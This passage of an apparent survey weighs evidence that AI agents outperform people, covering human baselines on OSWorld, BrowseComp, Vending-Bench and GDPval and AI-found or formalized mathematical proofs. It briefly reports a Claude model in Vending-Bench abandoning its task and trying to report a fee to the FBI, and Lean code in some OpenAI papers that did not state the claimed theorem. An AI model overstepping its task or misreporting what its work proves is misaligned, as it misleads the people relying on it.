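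For all ten faults, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the improvements were not just luck. This shows that the methods work, but not that they are better than what the researchers could have produced with a GPU and two days. Chen and colleagues say that they don't consider the trial a direct comparison, and that the strongest researchers at frontier laboratories might have done better.

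In a second experiment, the team started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. This is better evidence about the value of the ideas, because the agents could now test and revise both the human ideas and their own. It suggests that when tests are quick and use few resources, the starting idea matters less than the number of rounds of testing. The agents were never asked to pick out the promising proposals without running them, a skill that a separate test called TASTE measures.

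The study therefore supports the claim that agents can search at little expense for methods that beat an expert's first suggestion, and find them, when a trial takes half an hour and a computer can score it. It does not show that agents beat hired professionals on the same budget. That comparison would require giving the human researchers the same GPU time as the agents and the same chance to learn from their failures.

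### People working with agents

In practice, many researchers would do such a job together with an agent. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants worked on making a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

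Random assignment kept the better researchers from choosing the better model, and everyone did the same task, so this comparison is cleaner than most. But it covers a single task in a pilot, and script optimization gives the quick, automatic feedback that suits agents best.

The 1.8 figure compares two groups of people who both had an AI model. It doesn't compare people against agents, so it isn't an agent's score and doesn't support any of the senses of "superhuman". It also counts only the time people spent actively working, so a model that can work alone for longer would make its user look faster even if the whole job took just as long.

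Separating the contributions of people and agents would require three curves for the same script: people alone, agents alone, and both together. If Fable 5 alone did as well as Fable 5 with a researcher, the researcher would have added nothing. If Fable 5 alone improved quickly and then stopped, as the agents did on NanoGPT, any later gains by the pair would depend on the researcher. METR expects a well-run partnership to do at least as well as either side alone, but it cites a 2025 trial as evidence that people with AI can also do worse than people without it.

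## Benchmarks with a fixed human score

Testing people again for every new model is expensive, so most benchmarks reuse a human score that was measured once. A developer whose agent beats that score can say the agent has passed "human level" without testing more people. Unlike in the matched trials, the people and the agents may have worked years apart, under different rules and on different versions of the test. Four such comparisons cover computer use (OSWorld), web search (BrowseComp), running a small business (Vending-Bench) and professional office work (GDPval).

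### What a human baseline should include

Wei, Paskov and colleagues examined 115 published human baselines in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025). They concluded that existing baselines were too loosely run and too poorly documented to measure the difference between people and models reliably. Under their checklist, researchers should decide which population their participants represent, recruit enough of them, give them the same test items as the model, report the uncertainty in the result, and document how they ran the test.

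*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, has similar requirements. A developer should state how many people took part in its human baseline, what qualifications they had, how it recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no baseline should explain why.

Few human baselines are reported in this much detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks that test models on images and text. Forty-nine had a human baseline and 47 gave a numerical score, but only one stated a time limit for the human participants. That omission is serious for long tasks, because the time allowed can determine whether people or models score higher, as on RE-Bench.

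### OSWorld: students and two-minute tasks

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer. Its 369 tasks use ordinary programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. The agent sees the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. When it stops, a script written for that task checks the result, for example whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and an agent passes those by saying so.

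The human score comes from computer science students who had basic software skills but had not used these programs or seen the tasks before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks (267 of 369) correctly, and the median task took them 112 seconds. The paper's section on human performance does not give the number of students, their pay or a time limit. The best agent in 2024 scored 12.24%.

Agents have since scored well above the students, but on OSWorld-Verified, a version that did not exist when the students took the test. A table of developers' own figures in R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 85.0% in June 2026, and *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that the best agents exceeded 85% in July.

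XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, fixed more than 300 reported problems with the benchmark, mostly by changing the scoring scripts rather than the tasks (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). Many of the changes let the scripts accept more correct answers. For example, one task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and a solution is correct whether or not it changes the blank line between them. The lab kept the original study's human score of about 72%. Some of the students' answers that failed in 2024 might pass now, so that figure probably understates what they would score on the new version.

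*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Dong and colleagues re-examined 57 agent runs that OSWorld-Verified had scored as failures and found that the agent had completed the task in eight of them, or 14%. If the same share of the students' 102 failures were really successes, their score would rise from 72% to 76%. The same correction would raise Mythos 5 from 85% to 87%, so its lead would shrink from 13 points to 11. The 2024 scripts probably made more mistakes than the revised ones, in which case the students' score needs a larger correction. Dong and colleagues did not check for runs wrongly scored as successes.

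The set of tasks can differ slightly too. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page allows testers to leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. The students' score on the other 361 would be between 72% and 74%, depending on how many of those eight they passed.

Mythos 5's lead is larger than any of these corrections. It shows that agents complete small desktop chores more reliably than students who are new to the software. People who work in a spreadsheet every day would score much higher than those students, but nobody has measured their scores. The lead also doesn't show that agents are faster. OSWorld-Human, a 2025 study cited in *cua-speedrun* (2026), found that the agents of that time took longer than people on the same tasks.

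The scores are also weak evidence about RL. In 2025 XLANG Lab attributed the leading models' success mainly to large collections of recorded human demonstrations. It also found that scaffolds built around reasoning models such as o3 scored far above those models alone.

### What happens on longer computer tasks

OSWorld's two-minute tasks are far too short to count as long-horizon. In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released *OSWorld 2.0*, which has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following a tutorial, collecting receipts from an email account and a bank, and finding missing employee details in an old report. It must also react to an email that arrives partway through.

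Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completed only 20.6% of these longer tasks. It earned 54.8% of the partial credit, which the scoring program awards for reaching the roughly 27 checkpoints in each task. Success rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and none of the models in that analysis completed a task longer than 163 minutes. Each attempt by Opus 4.8 cost about $72, or roughly $350 per completed task.

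Scores rose quickly after that. The software company Vellum, quoting Anthropic, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a strict score of 41.7% and a partial score of 77.9%. These scores are for a revised set of tasks from August and can't be compared with scores on the June set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports 72.6% for that model, at about 40 minutes per task. This is probably a partial score, since a strict score that high would be far above Fable 5.1's. Its similarity to the students' 72.36% on the original OSWorld is a coincidence.

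Two people completed each OSWorld 2.0 task before its release to check that it was solvable, and the developers removed tasks that remained infeasible or ambiguous. The main results include no human success rate, so the scores show how much of this work agents can finish, but not whether a typical office worker would finish more.

### When a lead is too small to mean anything

A lead of 13 points survives a fair amount of error in the human score, but a lead of four may not. Suppose that five people take a benchmark and score 60%, 66%, 73%, 78% and 83%. Their mean is 72%, and the standard deviation of their scores is

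s = √[(12² + 6² + 1² + 6² + 11²) / 4] ≈ 9.2 points.

The standard error of the mean, which measures how much the mean typically varies between groups of five people, is s/√5 ≈ 4.1 points. With five people, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the sample mean, so the mean for all people of this kind could plausibly be from 61% to 83%.

An agent that scores 76% is four points above the group's mean, but it could easily be below the population's mean, and two of the five people beat it. With the same spread of scores, researchers would need about 23 people to reduce the margin of error to four points. The agent's score also varies from run to run, which adds to the uncertainty.

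Having more tasks does not solve this problem. If a single student had done all 369 OSWorld tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks would be √(0.724 × 0.276 / 369) ≈ 2.3 points, for a 95% margin of about 4.6. But that margin would describe how the same student would do on other tasks of this kind, not how other students would do. Readers therefore need to know how many people were tested, even when a benchmark has hundreds of tasks.

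### BrowseComp: hard searches with permission to quit

OpenAI's BrowseComp contains 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web but easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the question writers made sure another person could not answer the questions within ten minutes, and confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's search agent, Deep Research, got them wrong.

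OpenAI's paper *BrowseComp* (2025) reports that the question writers attempted 1,255 of the benchmark's questions, each taking questions written by someone else. They worked without AI assistants and could give up on a question after two hours. They gave up on 888 questions and answered 367, and 317 of those answers matched the reference answer. The human score is therefore about 25% of the questions attempted.

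In June 2026 Mythos 5 scored 88.0% working as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents, according to R&D World. The benchmark has more than a thousand questions, so sampling error cannot explain a gap of over 60 points from the human score. But the size of the gap depends on the rule about giving up and on how OpenAI chose the questions.

If people find answers at a constant rate, as in the earlier formula 1 − e^(−λt), a 25.3% success rate within two hours gives λ = −ln(1 − 0.253)/2 ≈ 0.146 per hour. At that rate, people would reach 88% after about 14.5 hours. This estimate is optimistic, because the questions left after two hours are harder than average and some people would never find the answer. Still, the human score of 25% depends on how long people searched as well as how well they searched. Nobody has tested whether people would match Mythos 5 if they had a couple of working days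 per question and a reason to continue.

The ten-minute rule removed questions that a person could answer quickly, so the human score was low by design. OpenAI also removed questions that its models of the time could answer, which lowered those models' scores. The benchmark therefore measures how well people and agents do on searches that are hard for both, not on searches in general.

The web has changed since people attempted these questions. Dong and colleagues warn that an agent with web access can find a benchmark's answers, or near copies of its questions, during a test. The question writers were less likely to find such material because they searched before the benchmark was public.

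A two-hour search is long for a person, but much of it consists of trying independent leads. Several searchers could divide these leads, and the team of agents scored five points higher than the single agent. A team of people would presumably also do better than one person. BrowseComp therefore only partly meets the definition of a long-horizon task. It is good evidence that agents search more persistently and thoroughly than people who may stop after two hours.

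### Vending-Bench: one person for five hours

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. The agent emails suppliers, orders products, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. The score is its net worth at the end, with unsold stock valued at the wholesale price. Each step is easy, but one week's orders determine what the machine can sell the next week, so a run is a long-horizon task.

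The human score comes from one person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand, used a chat interface with the same tools as the agents, and finished with $844.05 after five hours. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 and o3-mini averaged $906.86, both above the human score.

One person's score isn't enough to calculate a margin of error, because the formula for the variance of n scores divides by n − 1, which is zero here. Another beginner might have made $600 or $3,000. The person said that going bankrupt would be very unlikely however many times they played, and Backlund and Petersson expect people's scores to vary less than the models' scores. That is plausible, but Backlund and Petersson have no data to test it.

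The models' results varied widely. Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In its shortest run, it tried to stock products that had not yet arrived, declared the business closed, and tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The person did better than every model's worst run, but Backlund and Petersson point out that this comparison favours the person. If the person's single result and a model's five results came from the same distribution, the person would still beat the worst of the five five times out of six.

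The human and agent runs also ended at different points. The person played for five hours, which covered 67 simulated days. An agent's run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if it went bankrupt. Based on the paper's averages, a typical run lasted about 124 days for Sonnet and 107 for o3-mini. Sonnet therefore gained about $14 a day, the person about $5 and o3-mini about $4. On average, Sonnet outperformed the person even per day, but o3-mini finished ahead of the person only because it had more days to trade.

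*AutoVend* (2026) describes a newer version of the benchmark, Vending-Bench 2, which runs for a simulated year, so a 2026 model's final balance cannot be compared with the human score of $844 after 67 days. At the first participant's pace, one person would need about 27 hours to play a full year, and a proper baseline would need many people.

Agents do not beat humans in every similar simulation. *MerchantBench* (2026) has agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days, using almost 99,000 real product records. In 48 runs with eight models, the agents fell well short of the human baseline. Some agents could already beat one beginner on Vending-Bench in early 2025, but that is too little evidence for a general claim about running a business.

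### GDPval: professionals judged by other professionals

The human baseline in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a set of finished work rather than a single number. Professionals from 44 occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, turned real assignments into tasks and supplied a deliverable for each, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. They had at least four years' experience and 14 on average. The public set has 220 tasks, five for each occupation.

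Other professionals from the same occupation score a model by comparing its deliverable with the human one, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model on every task three times and had three people grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts were "well compensated", according to the paper, and had to pass an interview and a background check.

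The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 (*OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work*). Scores for newer models often come from a variant called GDPval-AA. Vellum lists Fable 5.1 at 1,853 points and Claude Opus 5 at 1,824 on the second version of this variant. The list compares models with one another and has no score for professionals, so the rise in points since GPT-5.2 does not show how often newer models would win comparisons with professionals.

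The 70.9% includes ties, so equal performance would score above 50%. If two equally good professionals tied in 20% of comparisons, each would win 40% and be rated "as good or better" in 60%. GPT-5.2 lost 29.1% of its comparisons, so it won more than it lost unless over 41.8% were ties. Sampling error is not a serious concern, because the margin of error would be about six points even if the nine comparisons on each task always agreed and only the 220 tasks counted as independent.

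Two graders gave the same verdict in only 71% of cases. Such noise usually makes a lead look smaller. In a simple model with no ties, 71% agreement means that each grader picks the better deliverable about 82% of the time. A model that was truly better on 80% of tasks would then win only 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 ≈ 69% of comparisons. But if graders share a preference for a certain style, that could bias the result in either direction. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have recognized some models, because OpenAI's used many em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

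GDPval has the best-qualified people of the four benchmarks, but they were not timed under test conditions. They reported their own times, which other professionals checked. The GDPval paper gives an average of about seven hours per task, but its table of the public tasks gives a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of five. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which adds new annotations to the same 220 tasks, gives a median of 2.34 hours. Even by the lowest of these figures, a typical task takes more than two hours, and each task is a single piece of work.

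Models' win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. That analysis covers models from 2025, but if the pattern still holds, GPT-5.2's average of 70.9% overstates its results on tasks that take a day or more. To support a claim about long tasks, OpenAI would need to publish the newest models' results by task length.

Like METR's tasks, these tasks also come with complete instructions, so they don't test whether a model can work out what needs doing. That is sometimes unclear in real workplaces, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. When OpenAI shortened the prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The Remote Labor Index, which the section on real work covers, applies a similar comparison to freelance projects.

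GDPval can also test the weaker claim that agents are faster at equal quality. GPT-5 produced its deliverables 90 times as fast as the professionals. But reviewing one took 109 minutes, and a professional who rejected it still had to do the work, which took 404 minutes on average. Patwardhan and colleagues treated GPT-5's 39% win rate as the chance of acceptance and calculated that people would work only 1.12 times as fast with the model as without it. The same formula with 70.9%, ignoring the model's running time, gives 404 / (109 + 0.291 × 404) ≈ 1.8.

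### Why a weak baseline can still be useful

A human score can be useful even if it is a poor measure of what the best people can do. Someone who wants help with desktop chores may only need to know whether an agent is as dependable as a computer-literate person, and the students tested for OSWorld are a fair stand-in for one. A fixed score also makes progress easy to follow. In July 2025, XLANG Lab reported that the best system scored 60.76%, which was 84.4% of the human score.

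An inexact human score matters less when agents pass it quickly. The students' true average on the revised OSWorld might be anywhere from 65% to 80%. The best agent scored below that whole range in July 2025 and above it by June 2026, so agents overtook the students between those dates wherever in the range the true average lies. On BrowseComp, agents lead by so much that modest errors in the human score make no difference.

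This defence works for the population and conditions that the researchers tested. It does not extend from students to office workers, or from two hours of searching to two days. It also fails for Vending-Bench, because a single result does not show how wide the plausible range is.

The table ranks the four comparisons by how well they support a claim that agents outperform people. GDPval ranks first because its human participants are experienced in the work and other professionals judge every model's output against theirs. BrowseComp ranks above OSWorld because its questions have not changed since people attempted them, the time rule for those people is known, and the agents' lead is much larger.

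| Rank | Benchmark | Source of the human score | Latest comparison | Truly long tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GDPval | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | GPT-5.2 as good or better in 70.9% of comparisons (December 2025) | Yes, mostly hours, some of them days |
| 2 | BrowseComp | Question writers who could quit after two hours | 88.0% against about 25% (June 2026) | Partly, since searchers can divide the leads |
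| 3 | OSWorld | Students new to the software | About 85% against 72%, on a revised test (July 2026) | No, the median is under two minutes |
| 4 | Vending-Bench | One beginner, for five hours | None for 2026 models, because the test changed | Yes, each run is one connected task |

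## Results that no person had obtained

Agents solved many open mathematical problems in 2026. These problems need no separate human baseline, because no person had solved them. Agents also turned some famous human proofs into a form that a computer can check, which is a different achievement because the theorems were already known. Two cases of each kind are well documented, and people contributed much more to some of them than to others.

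### Formalizing proofs that people had found

A proof written for mathematicians skips steps that its readers can fill in. To formalize it, someone rewrites it in a language such as Lean, making every step explicit so that a program can check each one. Mathematicians know how to do this, but it is slow. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a formalization project by the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, which took a community of volunteers about eighteen months.

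Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began leading a community effort to formalize it in 2024, with funding for five years. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents completed a formal proof in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and used about six billion output tokens. Anthropic describes the model the agents used as a general-purpose research system roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

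Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher behind the project, occasionally told the agents which theorem to finish next. The agents also had a great deal of earlier human work to draw on. They followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, built on Lean's main community library, Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what formalization can now do.

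The agents took eleven days, compared with five years for Buzzard's team, and much of that roughly 170-fold difference comes from running many agents at once and through the night. Fifty agents running around the clock for eleven days would put in 13,200 agent-hours, which is more than six years of full-time work for one person. The two projects also have different aims. Buzzard's team is writing general results for others to reuse, and for now it assumes some deep theorems from the 1980s. The agents proved everything, but only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs.

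In October 2026 the company Axiom Math formalized a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists them all, and the original proof that the list is complete runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and that the result is 43.1 million lines long.

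People did more here than in the Fermat run. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and includes the initial blueprint they gave the agents. The blueprint maps the statements to prove and how they depend on one another.

Lean rejects proofs with gaps, including gaps that human readers had overlooked, so the team had to do more than translate. It had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is true but whose published proof was wrong (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). Axiom's proof avoids the problem by another route, and the project also produced a new result in group theory. The repairs show what people and agents can do together, but they are weak evidence of what the agents could have done alone, because so many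 specialists were involved.

### Finding proofs that nobody had

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A cleverly scaled grid does better. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into units and gives about 8n pairs. The best choices of this kind give

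n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent sinks towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

An OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in May 2026. Points of a square grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems, in which far more pairs of numbers differ by a number of length one. For infinitely many n, the resulting arrangements of n points have at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. In a simplified version of the proof by outside mathematicians, δ is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture. One of them, Will Sawin, later showed that δ can be 0.014.

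OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) adds that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used Codex to improve the presentation. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of hours the model ran. The outside mathematicians checked the proof and shortened it. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Sawin, Bloom and others then used similar techniques on another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture.

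The other new proof concerns the permanent and the determinant, two quantities that have almost identical formulas. To compute the permanent of a square table of numbers, one picks a number from each row without using a column twice, multiplies the picks, and adds the products for every possible choice. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. For the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450 (Gil, 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*).

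Determinants are quick to compute even for large tables, but the best known method for permanents takes work that keeps doubling as the table grows, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method for permanents exists that uses only addition and multiplication. The conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP, where VP is the class of formulas that such methods can compute efficiently and VNP is a class that includes all of VP as well as the permanent.

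Mathematicians had been far from a proof. According to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, nobody in more than forty years had shown that computing the permanent of an m × m table takes more than about m² log m operations. For m = 50, that is around 14,000 operations, while a method whose work doubles with every row needs about 10¹⁵.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a proof that the number of operations grows faster than any polynomial in m, and OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later. An internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper, and formalized the proof in about 73,000 lines of Lean. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI's proof comes with about 440,000 lines of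 Lean.

The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. In the report, the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur says the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. Luck is an unlikely explanation for two companies succeeding on the same day. But the report doesn't give the number of agents or how long they ran, so this case can't show how long an agent can work alone.

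The November proof of VP ≠ VNP also answers a doubt that the unit distance result had left open. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, wrote in the remarks by Alon and colleagues that he first misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky. The VP ≠ VNP proof, by contrast, has to rule out every possible efficient method, including methods nobody has thought of.

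Anthropic and OpenAI describe these models' training only in general terms, so the proofs are not evidence that RL made them possible.

### What a machine check settles

Once Lean has checked a result, readers no longer have to worry that an expert missed a gap in the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, and it later withdrew three because of a sign error. Buzzard points out in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that none of the three came with Lean code.

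Buzzard stresses that people still have to check what the code proves. He gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would reject any proof of it. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did.

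Anthropic's goal statement fits on one line, so it was easy to compare with the real theorem. The statement about the simple groups rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard thinks the existence of Axiom's proof is by far the best evidence that those definitions are right. A wrong entry in the list of groups would probably have made the statement false, and then the agents could not have proved it.

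The checking program can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that let a tiny false proof of the theorem pass. Anthropic guarded against such bugs by running its proof through a second checker, which other developers had written independently in a different programming language. A false proof would have had to exploit bugs in both checkers to pass.

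### What decades of failure measure

Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem. These mathematicians are a far more demanding comparison than a benchmark's human score, because they had decades to work on the problem, strong motives, and each other's published work.

Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks mathematicians put most of their effort into proving the conjecture, because Erdős always believed it. To find the counterexample, as the model did, a mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant part of number theory. If one mathematician in ten met each of these conditions, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would have met all four. Bloom credits the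 model with "superhuman levels of patience" and broad technical knowledge, and says it often succeeds with approaches a person would dismiss.

Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by how much help an expert would need to find it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t,

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible ones. Ten bits of hints mean about a thousand possibilities, and forty bits mean about a trillion. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs only a short sequence, beginning with "look for a counterexample" and "generalize the best known construction". He suspects that the proof of a related Erdős conjecture, which two mathematicians found without AI, would have needed a good deal more.

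On this view, the problem stayed open for eighty years partly because few people looked in the right place. Gowers would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation, and he expects people will soon find it very hard to compete with AI at solving problems. He wrote this before VP ≠ VNP was proved, and nobody has published a similar estimate of how many hints that proof would have needed.

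### The attempts that did not work

Companies choose which problems to try and which results to announce. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main question for at least a decade. It said each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

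The ten correct proofs don't show whether a mathematician should expect the model to solve a particular problem, because the number of attempts is missing. Ten solutions from ten attempts would mean that the model solves nearly any problem of this kind. If there were 1,000 attempts, the success rate would be 1% and the cost per solution, counting failed attempts, would be $200,000.

The unit distance proof also came from running a model on a collection of Erdős problems. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who checked it, observes that the best autonomous results have come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a mathematician chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. Mathematicians rarely publish their failures either, so an agent's success rate would be hard to compare with a human's even if companies disclosed it. After checking the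 proof, OpenAI did measure how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation. That is more informative than a single success, but it covers a problem that a model was already known to be able to solve.

Some failures become public. In August 2026 Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, although it made progress on a related problem (Scientific American, *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*). AI helped to prove the hypothesis itself in November. A list of what agents cannot do in mathematics can therefore go out of date within three months.

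People also steer the attempts, sometimes only by encouraging the model. Anthropic used an encouraging prompt in its August work on prime numbers, and a similar one when Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In a project on breaking ciphers, the researchers told Claude that they were "not looking for low hanging fruit". Such prompts contain no mathematics, but people use them to tell the model that the problem is worth more effort, which a working mathematician has to judge alone.

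People and agents also have unequal resources. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents, directed by its mathematicians, to show in September that the equations of fluid flow can break down. This doesn't affect the claim that nobody had obtained the result, but no mathematician has that many assistants, so the result doesn't show what an agent can achieve with a person's resources.

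Mathematics also suits agents unusually well, because they can test their work before anyone else sees it, and most long tasks have no comparable test. Anthropic says Claude seems to use partly finished Lean proofs to check whether it is on the right track.

### One long task or thirty thousand short ones

The Fermat agents worked through Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University that divides a proof into "cards", each holding one statement and, eventually, its proof. The finished proof has 29,511 cards. If 50 agents worked for the full 11 days, each card took about 27 minutes of one agent's time on average, and the agents produced about 200,000 tokens per card. The average card was therefore much shorter than a long task, which would take hours.

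The platform also removed most of the dependence between cards. An agent could prove a card by assuming the statements it relied on, even if nobody had proved those yet. Once the statements were written, other agents could work on proving them at the same time and in any order.

Lean also kept errors from accumulating. If an agent proves each card correctly 99.9% of the time and nobody checks, the chance that all 29,511 proofs are right is 0.999^29,511, or about one in seven trillion. Because Lean rejects every faulty proof immediately, an agent that fails half the time only needs twice as many attempts. The earlier calculations, in which a small error rate ruins a long task, do not apply to work that a computer checks piece by piece.

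Choosing the statements was harder to divide, because they had to be true and together lead to Fermat's theorem. Lean could not determine in advance whether a statement was true, so the agents reviewed one another's. On the ninth day they found that one was false, corrected it, and finished that branch of the proof within three hours. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that one case would work. A second agent computed the case and found that it didn't. This planning was a single connected task that lasted 11 days, and the agents did it with little human help.

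However, no single agent had to keep track of the whole plan, because the platform stored it. In the first attempts, without Prove2Me, the agents lost track of the project's state, stopped cooperating effectively and, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), duplicated one another's work. Even in the finished proof, about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word copies of statements in other files, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The Fermat run therefore shows that a team of agents can complete a very long task with the right scaffold, but it is much weaker evidence that one agent could. Axiom's agents also began with a blueprint that people had supplied.

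How much a team helps depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Let W be the total work in agent-hours and D the length of that chain. If n agents are always kept busy when there is work available, the time T they need satisfies

max(W/n, D) ≤ T ≤ W/n + D.

For the Fermat proof, W is about 13,200 hours if there were 50 agents, so a single agent working at the same pace would have needed about a year and a half. The team finished in 11 days, so D was at most 264 hours and may have been far less. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring a task's length by the calendar time a large team needs, and by that measure the proof was at most an 11-day task for agents. When a proof depends on one unbroken line of thought, D equals W, and adding agents does not make it faster. The unit distance proof, which one model produced in a single attempt, is the closest of the four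 to this kind of work.

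## Agents doing real work

Paid work often lacks the exact goals and reliable checks of mathematical proofs and programming contests. The instructions may be incomplete, the data may be in a colleague's folder, and someone has to decide whether the result is good enough to use. AI companies and outside researchers have begun to test agents on tasks from actual jobs, and success rates are much lower than the contest results would suggest.

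### Requests from OpenAI's own researchers

OpenAI's researchers, a group that here includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure, give coding agents work throughout the day. The company uses records of these sessions to estimate how often the agents succeed. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains the method. An agent acting as a classifier looks for evidence of how each task turned out. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need and excludes those with uncertain outcomes.

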